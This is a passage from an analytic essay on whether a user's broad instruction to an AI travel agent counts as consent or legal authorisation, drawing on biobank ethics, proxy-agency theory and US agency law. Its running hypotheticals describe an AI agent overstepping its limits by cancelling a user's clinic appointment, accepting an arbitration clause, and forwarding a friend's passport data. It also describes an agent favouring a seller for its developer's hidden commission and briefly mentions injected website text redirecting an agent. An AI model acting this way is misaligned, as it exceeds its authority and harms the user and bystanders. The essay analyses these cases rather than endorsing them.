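The alternative is to ask donors again as new uses arise. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, propose a digital interface through which donors can accept or refuse studies, change their minds, and withdraw from one study without leaving the biobank. Donors' encrypted preferences would travel with the samples and data, so other researchers would know what each donor allowed. Kaye and colleagues argue that when research stays open-ended for years, donors should be able to change their participation during that time.

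Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, had already examined earlier versions of this idea. They acknowledged that giving donors more control was probably the best argument for it, but worried that it could encourage the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for treatment, and leave ethical review to individual donors. They concluded that broad consent remained a good solution, and that biobanks could improve it by borrowing the newer methods of communication. The Ethics Blog (2013), discussing their article, pictured hundreds of thousands of donors spending the rest of their lives as gatekeepers for samples they gave decades ago.

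Kaye and colleagues replied to critics who feared "consent fatigue" that donors could use the interface to give broad consent and then hear nothing more. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, find this evasive. They argue that an interface that also offers broad consent is a useful tool but not a rival form of consent. If supporters of dynamic consent instead mean that broad consent is never informed enough, they must refuse it even from donors who prefer it, and Bruns and Winkler cite a study of German cancer patients in which most preferred it. A biobank could tell donors about every study and let them withdraw, without asking them to approve each one.

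For an AI agent, this would mean reporting each step and carrying on unless the traveller objects. That works for a hotel room with free cancellation, but not for a non-refundable fare, because by the time she reads the message it is too late to get her money back.

Bruns and Winkler also deny that more choices always mean more autonomy. Their fictional donor, Melvin, allows one study and refuses another. He may have decided on a whim, pressed the wrong button or been biased against a female researcher. Dynamic consent would enforce his choice anyway, but Bruns and Winkler see no duty to enforce it. Part of this argument applies to travellers, who can also press the wrong button. But a traveller who refuses an airline because she dislikes its uniforms is deciding how to spend her own money, so she doesn't need a better reason.

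The practical case against asking again is also different for AI agents. Biobanks have to find people who moved house years ago, whereas the traveller is easy to contact because she is probably holding her phone. But asking her could take up more of her attention, because an AI agent may reach dozens of decisions in an hour.

### Where the biobank precedent fails

Broad consent in medicine depends on someone reviewing later decisions. According to *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, researchers may reuse a sample without new consent only if the use falls within the scope of the original consent and meets other requirements, such as approval from an ethics committee. *Patients’ decision to contribute to a biobank* lists committee approval of all future projects among the safeguards that make broad consent reasonable. *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking* reports that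 Dutch review boards generally do not accept blanket consent. They require donors to agree to a particular research area, and they keep later uses under oversight.

Most people who use AI agents have no equivalent of an ethics committee, which can reject a study that fits a donor's consent because the study is badly designed or too risky. No such reviewer looks at a traveller's itinerary before an AI agent pays for it. Claude Code has a classifier that reviews its actions, but the classifier comes from the same company and checks those actions against the user's request.

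She could try to review it herself. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, effective human oversight requires that the person responsible be able to intervene, have access to the relevant facts, hold the authority to act and have procedures to follow when something goes wrong. AI agents make each of these harder. A supervisor may see only the final output when the decisive event was an earlier exchange with another company's service. For example, a traveller who receives a finished itinerary can judge the hotel, but not what the agent gave away to get it. The other company may also control the logs, and the agent may act faster than anyone could review.

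The two settings also involve different kinds of harm. Bruns and Winkler describe the risks to biobank donors as mainly informational, such as being identified from their data. A donor who withdraws can stop further use of her sample. An AI agent that books a holiday can spend money, accept contracts and change appointments, and withdrawing consent does not reverse any of these.

### The passport and the appointment

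Suppose the AI agent accepts a booking site's terms, which include an arbitration clause, and sends the traveller's passport data to a broker. Some of this is unavoidable, because booking sites require customers to accept terms and a traveller flying abroad normally has to supply passport details. If she knows this, her request for a foreign holiday is good evidence that she permits the agent to accept terms and supply those details.

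The arbitration clause is different, because another site might sell the same seat without one. She might agree to "tick the box that completes the booking" but refuse to "give up going to court", although on this site a single click does both. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, criticises disclosing terms and then asking for agreement, because people accept complex terms that they have no power to negotiate. Her own click would therefore have been weak evidence that she consented to the clause. The AI agent's click is even weaker evidence, because she never had the terms in front of her.

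Whether the traveller permitted the transfer of her passport data depends on why the broker wants it. If the broker needs the data to issue the ticket, the transfer is a means of getting her on the flight. If the broker keeps the data to sell to advertisers, that is a use she did not ask for. *The ethics of biobanking* holds that people can permit the use of personal data for a financial transaction without permitting other uses, just as a patient who gives blood for a diagnosis has not allowed the clinician to make art with it. If hackers later steal the data from a broker that needed it for the ticket, the traveller had accepted at most some risk of theft, and the broker still had a duty to guard against it.

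Her consent also cannot cover the passport of a friend travelling with her. In Singh's example, software that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends must obtain their consent as well as hers. An AI agent could easily miss the need for the friend's consent if it found both passports in the same shared folder.

The inference takes more steps for the medical appointment. If the appointment is on 6 May and the only affordable week runs from 3 to 10 May, taking the affordable holiday means missing the appointment. But if the traveller has forgotten the date, or does not know that the other weeks are too expensive, opacity means we cannot infer from her wanting the holiday that she agrees to miss the appointment.

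If the AI agent buys the flights and leaves the appointment alone, missing the appointment is a side effect. The traveller may notice the clash and give up whichever she values less. If the agent cancels the appointment, it makes that choice for her. The cancellation is then a means of clearing the dates, but the task did not require it. A request for a holiday ordinarily assumes dates on which the person can go, so the agent could have reported that it found no affordable week when she was free.

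She presumably gave the AI agent access to her calendar so that it could find free dates, and access for that purpose does not include permission to cancel her clinic appointment. A late diagnosis is also a different kind of harm from a disappointing hotel. She may have accepted the risk of a disappointing hotel, but the $3,000 limit does not show how she would weigh the two. She could reverse the cancellation only if the clinic had not yet given the slot to someone else.

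An explicit instruction to "move anything that clashes" would strengthen the case for consent. Even then she may have been thinking of lunches.

### Accepting a procedure and its results

A defender of open-ended consent can accept that the traveller never agreed to a particular flight or fare, but argue that she did not need to. People often bind themselves to a result by agreeing to the way of reaching it. If two friends agree that the loser of a coin toss will pay a restaurant bill, the loser cannot fairly complain about having to pay. In the same way, the traveller can agree to whatever the AI agent chooses within certain limits. The description "whatever it chooses" already includes the 5:40 a.m. flight, so her consent does not have to transfer from one description to another.

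According to this reply, she consents by deliberately choosing to let something else decide, which is more than tacit consent inferred from her silence. The reply also explains how broad consent can be informed when the donor knows nothing about the later studies. But the coin toss is a favourable example, because both friends know the odds, the stakes and how a coin works.

The traveller must know that she is choosing a procedure. Someone who dismissed a notice about a new default setting may think that the AI agent will still ask her before it buys. The traveller also needs some idea of how the agent makes choices, such as whether it gives up refunds to save money. O'Neill suggests giving people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more and an easy way to withdraw. Their consent is then genuine, because they can check for themselves that nobody has deceived or coerced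 them. A traveller might learn more from previewing a few sample bookings than from reading a long document.

The AI agent must then follow the procedure she accepted. The loser of a coin toss can refuse to pay if the coin had two heads. A traveller could similarly reject a hotel that the agent chose because the agent's developer earned a secret commission, or because hostile text on a website redirected it. She would need records of more than the final booking to discover either problem.

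The procedure also needs limits on what it can decide. A friend who loses the toss has to pay for dinner, but he doesn't have to hand over his car. For the holiday, the limits might cover refunds, contracts and personal data as well as price. The person authorising the agent cannot waive other people's rights, so the friend whose passport is in the folder has to agree separately.

If the task had limits of this kind, and the traveller could inspect the choices and had a day to cancel, she could reasonably be held to a flight she dislikes. Her consent would cover a cancelled medical appointment only if she had knowingly allowed the AI agent to trade her medical care for a cheaper week.

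## Permission to act and authority to act for someone

If the traveller did permit the AI agent to cancel her medical appointment, she could not complain that the cancellation wronged her. But it would still be unclear whether *she* had cancelled the appointment or the agent had done so with her permission.

Consent removes a duty. When a woman lends her car to a friend, the friend no longer has a duty to leave it alone, but the driving is still the friend's act, not hers. Authorisation transfers a power. If she signs a document letting the friend sell the car for her, and the friend agrees a sale with a buyer, she has sold her car and has to hand it over.

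In the holiday example, passing on the traveller's passport data needs only her permission. Accepting a fare or an arbitration clause in her name also needs a power, because it puts her under new obligations. Cancelling the appointment needs one too, because it changes her arrangement with the clinic. Writers on AI agents often use "consent" for both permission and power. Rida's title, for instance, asks who is "consenting" when an AI agent says "I agree", although agreeing to a contract for someone else means exercising a power.

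Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, bases a theory of acting through others on this distinction. Adamo (2023), in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans*, a doctoral thesis about the legitimacy of states, instead treats consent and delegation as two forms of authorisation. For Adamo, consent mainly protects a person's body and property, as when she lets her brother use her car for the day. When she delegates, she gives someone else her power to do something, usually because she lacks the time or skill to do it herself. This explains well why people delegate, but it is less useful for a disputed booking. It counts both the brother who borrows the car and a friend who sells it for her as authorised, although only the sale is her own act.

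### Acting through a proxy

A proxy is someone whose act, under the right conditions, counts as the principal's act. Garcia-Godinez's account, which builds on the work of the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, has four elements: authorisation, participation, representation and responsibility.

Authorisation is a formal or informal agreement by which a principal transfers to a proxy her own power to do something. Both participate by contributing intentionally. When an owner sells a house through an estate agent, for example, the sale consists of two events, the owner's authorisation and the estate agent's execution of it. The proxy represents the principal, which means that other people can treat the proxy's act as the principal's. Both are responsible because they chose to enter the arrangement and accepted its risks.

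Representation also depends on the third party. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, points out that a spokesperson's words count as a company's announcement only if the audience can recognise that she is speaking in that role. An AI agent that logs in to a clinic's website with the traveller's password might not meet this condition, because to the clinic it would look like the traveller herself.

The principal is the author only of acts within the proxy's power. In one of Garcia-Godinez's examples, a spokesperson announces that her company has introduced safeguards. If the company authorised the statement, the company made the announcement and must compensate anyone it harms. If she ignored her instructions, she is the author and must compensate the company, although the company may also be liable for failing to supervise her.

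Garcia-Godinez treats blame separately from compensation. If a principal and a proxy sell a house that both know is defective, they share the blame because the sale needed contributions from both. Either could have an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. A traveller could therefore owe compensation for something an AI agent did within its authority, even if she was not to blame for it.

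The account also explains how a person can count as having done something she did not foresee. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best. He intentionally handles his investments through her, and he counts as buying the shares she picks, although he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, a traveller whose proxy picked the 5:40 a.m. flight would have bought that flight without intending to buy it in particular.

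Garcia-Godinez puts a limit on this. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy, leaves the wording to her, and she uses derogatory language. The company has announced a policy, but it may not be the author of the insult. This seems to differ from the investment case because investing money requires choosing particular investments, while announcing a policy doesn't require insulting anyone. A non-refundable fare is closer to the investment case, since buying a flight means choosing a fare, though the traveller could reply that refundable fares were also on sale. She has a better case for disowning travel insurance, because the task did not require it.

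### Delegates and trustees

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described a representative as an "actor" whose words and deeds belong to an "author". People who give a representative "authority without stint" own everything he does in their name, while people who set limits own only what he does within them. By this rule, a traveller who told an AI agent to do whatever it takes would own a great deal of what it did. The traveller with a $3,000 budget has limited only the price.

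Hanna Pitkin objected in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Hobbes looks only at how representation begins and offers no standard for judging whether a representative then does the job well. For Pitkin, representing people is the activity of acting in their interest and being responsive to their wishes.

Garcia-Godinez sees some affinity with Pitkin but denies that a proxy must serve the principal's best interests. The proxy is obliged to carry out the authorised act, which may turn out badly for the principal. On this view, if the AI agent books a dull hotel that brings the total to $2,990, the purchase could count as the traveller's own. She could complain that the agent should have found a better hotel only if it had some further duty, perhaps from a contract or from agency law.

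Political theorists also disagree about how much judgement a representative should use. A delegate follows the instructions of the people he represents, while a trustee, in the non-legal sense used here, does what he thinks is best for them. In one of Adamo's examples, a voter who is too ill to go out asks her friend Maggie to mark the ballot for a named candidate. Maggie is a delegate, and she would misuse her authority if she voted for someone she considered wiser. The person who manages Ludwig's investments is closer to a trustee.

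An AI agent with an open-ended goal cannot be purely a delegate, because the traveller has left it no instructions about most of the choices. But she can rely on its judgement about hotels without relying on it about her health. Pitkin argues that a representative may depart from people's wishes but should have a good reason based on their interests and be able to explain it to them. Voters can remove a politician whose explanation they reject, but the traveller needs the explanation before the AI agent buys a non-refundable fare.

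She can also delegate the planning and keep the decision. Adamo compares states with experts such as nutritionists. A client who pays a nutritionist for a diet plan has no obligation to follow it, even if ignoring it might be foolish. Similarly, if an AI agent only drafts an itinerary, she has no obligation to follow it.

### Choices the plan leaves open

Adamo adopts the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning, in which a plan is a structure of intentions about ends and means. Someone who intends to take a solo trip to the mountains then forms intentions about which mountain to climb, which train to catch, when to buy the tickets and what to pack. These intentions must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and she must believe that they will achieve her end. She should not plan to hike in high heels if she believes they would stop her reaching the top.

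A person planning her own trip works out the means as she goes, and when she delegates an open-ended goal, she hands over that part of the planning too. Her authorisation can therefore cover choices that nobody has made yet. It does not necessarily cover every choice that serves the goal, because those choices also have to fit with her other plans.

According to Adamo, plans are useful only if people normally treat them as settled, since someone who reconsidered at every turn would never finish anything. Adamo also lists good reasons to reopen a plan. The planner may have relied on a false belief, her values may have changed, or something more important may have come up. She may also have forgotten an earlier commitment, such as a dinner promised to a friend, which she has to work around once she remembers it.

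The traveller's medical appointment is a commitment of this kind. An AI agent that cancels it to keep the holiday dates has revised a separate plan, which she had not delegated.

Good human assistants often rearrange their employers' diaries, but usually because the employer has put them in charge of the diary. Similarly, a traveller who asks an AI agent to "sort out my May" delegates more authority than one who asks it for a holiday.

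### What nobody can authorise

A principal can transfer only a power she has. In Garcia-Godinez's example, someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. No one can authorise a killing either. A mafia boss may claim to "authorise" a hitman, but he has no such power to transfer, just as a player who buys a country in a board game has no claim to it when the game is over. Adamo similarly treats the delegation of an immoral act as void, so the hitman acquires no duty to kill and his employer acquires no right to demand it.

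The employer can still be complicit in the killing without being its author, even though on Garcia-Godinez's account he has not killed anyone by proxy. Garcia-Godinez contrasts proxy agency with a theory from the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward, who traces accountability through promises, requests and commands. In that theory, if the person who decides on an act has a wrongful purpose, that purpose carries over to the act when someone else performs it. Garcia-Godinez replies that this fits a servant but not a true proxy, who acts autonomously and for reasons of its own. If AI agents are more like servants than proxies, Bazargan-Forward's theory may be the better guide when a user gives one a wrongful instruction, such as to pay for a holiday with a stolen card.

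The traveller could have cancelled her own appointment with a phone call, so she could also have authorised someone else to cancel it. The limit on transferable powers therefore does not rule out the cancellation, and the objection is that her instruction did not extend that far. Suppose her calendar also showed her husband's appointment, and the AI agent cancelled that one. No wording of her instruction could have authorised this unless he had given her authority over his appointments.

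For the same reason, a user cannot consent on behalf of bystanders. The company owes its duty not to pass on a friend's passport data to the friend, so the traveller cannot waive it or authorise an agent to waive it. Giving a broader instruction would not change this, nor would ticking a box to confirm that everyone in the party has agreed. If the friend has not agreed, the traveller has made a false statement and the friend's rights are unchanged. Similarly, the traveller cannot give an AI agent permission to use an airline's website if the airline has refused that permission.

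The friend can solve this by saying, "Book for both of us, and here is my passport." That makes the traveller the friend's proxy. Garcia-Godinez allows a proxy to appoint further proxies unless the original authorisation rules this out, expressly or by implication, so the traveller might be able to pass the task on. But a friend who expected the traveller to type in the passport number herself may not have meant to let software search the whole document folder.

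Bazargan-Forward has also argued that a person can "vest" some of her personal permissions in someone else. People are often free to favour themselves in ways that an impartial stranger would not be. For example, a traveller may take the last cheap seat without asking whether another passenger needs it more. If she can vest that permission, whoever books for her may do the same on her behalf. Garcia-Godinez accepts that such transfers are possible but does not class them as proxy agency, because they transfer a permission but no power. On either view, the traveller cannot pass on a permission to cancel another passenger's booking, because she never had one.

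### Whether software can be a proxy

Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez write about people and organisations and don't consider AI agents as proxies. Both set demanding conditions for being a proxy. For Garcia-Godinez, a proxy must be able to act intentionally and make its own decisions, and it must accept its role. On this account, a map that helps someone find a house is only a means of getting there, not a proxy.

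Acceptance matters because other people can impose some roles by force. Ludwig's example is the prisoner of war, whose captors expect certain behaviour and enforce it with sanctions. A proxy, by contrast, takes part willingly, and the principal has to take part too. A court-appointed guardian who manages a child's money acts in the child's name, but Ludwig denies that the guardian is the child's proxy, because the child authorised nothing.

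Whether an AI agent can have intentions depends partly on what an intention is. Bratman characterises intentions as states that control conduct, resist reconsideration and lead to further reasoning about means. An AI agent that stores a plan, searches for flights that fit it and revises the plan when a flight sells out has states that do at least some of this. But Garcia-Godinez relies on Donald Davidson's theory, in which an act is intentional only under a description that connects it to the agent's reasons, meaning its beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have either. A model can print a reason for choosing a flight, but that reason may not have produced the choice.

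Showing that an AI agent has accepted its role is harder still. It might reply "I'll book that for you", but its developer trained it to take on such tasks, so the role looks more imposed than accepted. Models do refuse some requests, however, so the reply is at least not automatic.

### Who cancelled the appointment

Suppose first that AI agents do meet these conditions. The traveller's instruction did not mention her other commitments, so the agent went beyond its power when it cancelled her appointment. It is therefore the author of the cancellation and owes her compensation. But it has no money, and Rida notes that nobody can sue it under European law. She would have to seek compensation from the company that supplied it, on some ground other than the agent's own responsibility. If she had told the agent to "move anything that clashes" and that instruction covered medical care, she would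 be the author of the cancellation herself.

If AI agents are only instruments, there is no proxy, and the author of an act is whoever was using the tool. That could be the traveller. She would then have cancelled her own appointment, much as someone who sets up an automatic email reply has sent each of the replies. She would have done it unintentionally, since she had a reason to book a holiday and no reason to miss the clinic. But she would be in a worse position than a principal, who can disown an act that exceeds her proxy's authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the traveller would have to argue that the product was defective or that its maker failed to warn her.

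The user of the tool could also be the company. Garcia-Godinez allows organisations to be proxies, as when a law firm represents a client, and discusses an IT company that another organisation hires to install an AI system. When the system breaks data protection rules, the IT company is the proxy that must pay. By analogy, the company behind the travel software would be the traveller's proxy, and it would have exceeded its authority by cancelling her appointment. It could reply that it never agreed to act for her and only supplied a tool. It could also reply that none of its staff meant to cancel anything, but this is weaker, because a company that sets up software to carry out customers' requests can hardly claim that the results are nobody's doing.

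An AI agent could also be something between a proxy and a tool. Garcia-Godinez separates the authorship of an act from the ownership of its consequences. A dog's owner may have to pay for what the dog breaks, although nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. An employer may likewise have to pay for an employee's negligence, although the negligent conduct remains the employee's. If an AI agent is like the dog, the cancellation has no author in the theory's sense, but the traveller or the company may still own its consequences.

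It may be a long time before anyone knows whether AI agents are tools or proxies. Until then, people can compare the consequences of each mistake. If AI agents are tools but people treat them as proxies, responsibility for unauthorised acts falls on something that cannot answer for them, and the traveller or the clinic is left with the loss. The opposite mistake makes a person or company carry some responsibility that belongs elsewhere. The first mistake is worse for whoever suffers the harm, which is a reason to hold a person or company responsible in either case. For the cancelled appointment, there is more reason to choose the company, because it could have made the software ask before cancelling anything, and the traveller had no warning that requesting a holiday put her appointment at risk.

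The theory of proxy agency is of little use for understanding the position of the clinic, which never realised that anyone was acting for the patient. Whether it was entitled to rely on the cancellation depends on how the situation appeared to the clinic.

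## How agency law reads a broad instruction

The clinic received what looked like an ordinary cancellation from its patient. Agency law has rules for third parties like the clinic, but courts developed them for human delegates, and whether software can be a legal agent is a separate dispute. Suppose instead that the traveller gives her instruction, "book me a week's holiday for under $3,000", to her nephew. He agrees, and she gives him her payment card, passport details and access to her email and calendar.

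The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the rules that American courts most often cite. Under section 1.01, the nephew is her legal agent because both of them have agreed that he will act for her and under her control. They do not need a written contract, and she does not have to pay him. The relationship is fiduciary, so he must put her interests before his own in everything connected with the task. His authority determines what he can commit her to.

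### Actual authority

Actual authority is the power a legal agent has because of what the principal expressed to him. Under section 2.02, it covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply. It also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when he decides how to act. Lawyers call the part the principal stated express authority and the rest implied authority.

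Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a text for law students, gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol on the principal's account, because the journey requires it, but may not sell a house. Similarly, the nephew may open an account with a booking site and pay a card fee, although his aunt mentioned neither.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares implied authority with the familiar computer science problem that nobody can list in advance everything a system should and should not do. Developers try to fill the gap by training models to follow human values, while agency law applies a standard of reasonableness and makes the legal agent liable if he exceeds his authority.

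Section 2.02 also explains what makes his understanding reasonable. If he knows what she means by a word, he must use that meaning, however unusual it is. For example, if he knows that her holiday budgets always include meals, he cannot spend $2,990 on flights and a hotel. If he knows of no special meaning, the test is how a reasonable person in his position would interpret her words in context. The context includes any facts he has notice of. It also includes his fiduciary duty, so he cannot choose the interpretation that earns him the most hotel points.

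A belief the principal never revealed does not limit the legal agent's authority. If she assumes that every airline ticket is refundable and he has no reason to suspect that she does, he can still have authority to buy a non-refundable one. Agency law is closer here to Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle than to the mental account of consent, although it judges the evidence from the legal agent's position.

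Authority also depends on timing. Suppose he buys a non-refundable ticket at eleven o'clock, and at noon his aunt learns that her mother is in hospital. The purchase was authorised, even though it now looks like a mistake. If he had known about this before buying, he might have had no authority to buy that ticket. Under section 3.09, actual authority ends once circumstances should lead a legal agent to conclude that the principal would no longer want him to act, so an instruction can come to authorise less even if its wording stays the same.

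### Acts that need clearer words

An act can serve the principal's objective and still fall outside a broad instruction. The leading illustration is the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* In 1998 Alma Duncan signed a power of attorney, a document that appoints someone to act for the signer. It allowed her daughter, Donna Ping, to do "any, all, and every act and thing whatsoever" that was necessary, and these powers were to be interpreted liberally. After Mrs Duncan had a stroke in 2006, Ms Ping moved her to a nursing home and signed the admission papers without reading them. They included an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration. Mrs Duncan died some months later, Ms Ping sued for negligence, and the home tried to send the claim to arbitration.

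The Kentucky Supreme Court held that Ms Ping had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement. The power of attorney gave her specific powers over property, money and medical care, and the court interpreted its general words as covering only what those powers required. If the general words had given her authority over everything, the specific ones would have been pointless.

The court also relied on comment h to section 2.02, which concerns the consequences of an act for the principal. Even when an instruction leaves room for discretion, a reasonable legal agent should doubt that it covers three types of act:

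- crimes and torts (wrongs for which the victim can sue);
- acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage;
- acts with legal consequences that are significant and separate from the transaction she asked for.

Paying for the holiday with a stolen card belongs to the first type. The second type would include giving away the traveller's money, and perhaps even ticking a box that adds a charitable donation to the bill. For the third, the comment suggests considering whether someone in the principal's situation would probably anticipate the act, given her request.

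Courts in other states have applied similar reasoning to people who make medical decisions for a relative. In *Reno v. Continuum at Sharmar, Inc* (2026), a daughter had written authority over "all matters relating to" her mother's health care. The Colorado Court of Appeals held that such a document does not authorise a voluntary arbitration agreement unless it expressly mentions one. In *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC* (2024), a health care agent signed one contract for admission to a nursing facility and another for arbitration. The California Supreme Court held that signing the second was not a health care decision. In *Dickerson v. Longoria*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland likewise found no authority to give up the principal's right to go to court and have a jury trial.

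These cases leave open whether the nephew can accept a booking site's arbitration clause. In the Kentucky and Colorado cases, the patient could have moved in without agreeing to arbitrate, so signing was not necessary to the task. The Colorado Court of Appeals expressly left open what would happen if arbitration were a condition of admission, and noted that Tennessee's highest court has distinguished on that ground an earlier decision enforcing such an agreement. Booking sites usually offer their terms as a package, so the nephew may have to accept the clause to buy a ticket there. His authority would then depend on whether another site sold a similar ticket without the clause, and on what disputes the clause covered. Open Casebook gives the example of a seller of old books who slips in a clause requiring arbitration of the buyer's claims for childhood bullying. No reasonable legal agent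 would think that an instruction to buy books covered such a clause.

Courts also differ on how much authority general wording gives an agent. An earlier Colorado panel had held that authority over medical decisions extends to signing admission forms, including arbitration agreements, unless the document restricts it. The 2026 panel disagreed, but it quoted with approval a rule that an unlimited power of attorney is enough to authorise an arbitration agreement. The Kentucky court held that Mrs Duncan's power of attorney did not authorise one, although it was nearly unlimited.

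### Powers of attorney and express grants

Legislatures have made some of these limits more definite. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model statute that American states can adopt, and the Mississippi Secretary of State (2008) has published its text with the official comments. Under section 201(a), a legal agent may do the following only if the document expressly allows it:

1. set up, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime;
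2. make a gift;
3. create or change a right of survivorship, by which a surviving co-owner takes the whole of a property;
4. choose or change a beneficiary, for example of a life insurance policy;
5. delegate the authority to someone else;
6. give up the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including one in a retirement plan;
7. exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary, if she may delegate them;
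8. refuse property on the principal's behalf, an item that states may leave out.

The official comment explains that these acts are on the list because they put the principal's property and her estate plans at risk. A document that lets the legal agent do everything the principal could do still does not authorise any of them. States continue to adopt the rule, including in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) and the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024).

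Outside the list, general authority under the Act is very wide. Section 203 lets the legal agent make contracts "on terms agreeable to the agent", cancel contracts, read the principal's messages and submit an existing claim to alternative dispute resolution. A person with a general power of attorney could therefore buy a non-refundable ticket without express permission. The Act doesn't apply to powers to make health care decisions, so it wouldn't settle the argument about the clinic.

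The express-grant rule is part of a bargain with third parties. Banks and other businesses often hesitated to accept powers of attorney. In a survey cited in the official comments, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting them accepted, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Act can make a business liable for refusing a valid document without good reason. In exchange, the business need not investigate the legal agent, according to the official commentary on the Maine Legislature's website. Because the business need not investigate, the list in section 201(a) helps protect the principal against abuse by the legal agent. Under section 119, a business that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith can generally rely on it unless it knows the legal agent is exceeding his authority. The nephew has only an informal instruction, so neither he nor the airline benefits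 from this rule.

French law draws the line by the kind of act. Under article 1988 of the Civil Code, a mandate in general terms covers only acts of administration. The representative needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property or to perform any other act of ownership. Article 1989, which dates from 1804, adds that the power to settle a dispute does not include the power to submit it to arbitration. American courts showed similar caution in the nursing home cases. A bank or buyer can apply these categories without working out what the representative reasonably understood. They are less useful for the holiday, because a mandate to book one trip is already a special mandate, and deciding which acts are accessory to the booking still takes judgement.

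### How things look to the third party

A legal agent can sometimes bind the principal without actual authority. Section 2.03 calls this power apparent authority. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

If the aunt told the clinic last year that her nephew manages her appointments, the clinic can reasonably rely on a cancellation from him, even if she has since told him privately to leave her medical appointments alone. His own assurance that she lets him manage them isn't enough. Riedl and Desai give the example of a company whose employee has the title of vice-president on her business cards and in her email signature. A supplier may rely on these when it signs a large contract with her, so the company has to be careful about the impression it creates.

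Apparent authority fits badly if the nephew logs in to the clinic's website as his aunt, because the clinic does not know he exists and so has no belief about his authority. Section 2.05 may fit better. It protects a third party who changes its position because it believes a transaction is on someone's account, if that person carelessly caused the belief, or knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. Whether sharing a password is careless probably depends on what else it opens and what the nephew was supposed to do with it.

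He might instead book a hotel in his own name without mentioning his aunt. According to Riedl and Desai, the hotel can hold him to the contract, since he is the only party it knows about. His aunt may be liable too. Under section 2.06, a principal whose existence was hidden cannot rely on private instructions that gave her legal agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have expected.

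### Duties while the task is under way

Section 8.09 requires the nephew to stay within his actual authority and to follow his aunt's lawful instructions. If she writes halfway through the search that she will not change planes, he has to obey, even if he thinks a connection through Frankfurt is a bargain.

The nephew must also keep her informed. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires a legal agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to his duties. If every affordable week clashes with her clinic appointment, she would want to know, so that she can choose between raising the budget and moving the appointment. He does not have to report all forty flights he looked at.

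A legal agent's duty of loyalty applies to choices within the budget his principal sets. Riedl and Desai imagine a buyer who will pay up to $500 for an item that one seller offers at $425 and another at $450. An AI agent chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The buyer gets what she asked for within her limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human legal agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty.

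The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but section 8.06 sets conditions. The legal agent must act in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose the material facts, unless she already knows them or has indicated that she doesn't want to know them. Her consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. "You may act in your own interest" would be too broad to meet this requirement, but "You may take the usual commission from hotels" might meet it if she knows roughly what the commission is.

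The nephew may want help from a friend who knows the airlines. Under section 3.15, he can appoint the friend as a subagent only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so, and he is then responsible to his aunt for what the friend does. She may not mind if the friend compares fares, but she gave her passport details to her nephew, so he should hesitate before forwarding them.

She can withdraw her nephew's authority whenever she likes, even if she promised not to. Under section 3.10, the withdrawal takes effect when he has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer, so if she once told the clinic that he handles her appointments, she needs to tell the clinic that he no longer does.

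### Approval after the event

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, ratification gives the act the same legal effect as if the legal agent had acted with actual authority. The principal can ratify in words or through conduct that reasonably indicates acceptance, such as using a ticket after learning how her nephew came to buy it.

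Section 4.06 protects her only if she did not know the material facts and did not realise that she was missing them. Suppose he lacked authority to buy a non-refundable ticket and forwards a confirmation that does not mention refunds. If she replies "lovely, thank you" without realising that anything is missing, she has not ratified the purchase. But if she can see that the fare conditions are behind a link and accepts the booking without opening it, a court may decide that she took the risk.

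Other limits protect the airline. Under section 4.07 she must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, so she cannot keep the low price and reject the conditions that came with it. Under section 4.05 her ratification has no effect if it comes too late, for instance after the airline has withdrawn from the deal.

Ratification has much the same legal effect as prior authority, but the consent comes after the act. Although the aunt's later acceptance changes who owes what to whom, her nephew had no permission when he bought the ticket and breached his duty to her.

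She also has worse options after the purchase. Before it, she could have had a refundable ticket for a little more money. Now she can keep the ticket or dispute it with the airline, and she may keep it only because a dispute would be worse. Under section 4.02, if she ratifies the purchase to avoid a loss, her nephew cannot use the ratification as a defence against her, so she can take the flight and still claim from him. She would gain little by ratifying the cancellation of the clinic appointment, since she would only give up her complaint about it.

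### The $50, the fare and the appointment

Riedl and Desai describe a principal who lets a legal agent spend up to $100 on sending a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. The agent finds a courier for $95 and a postal service for $75. Given recent problems with the post, choosing the courier would probably be reasonable and therefore authorised. If the agent instead spends $150 and this exceeds the authority given, the agent has to pay the $50 difference.

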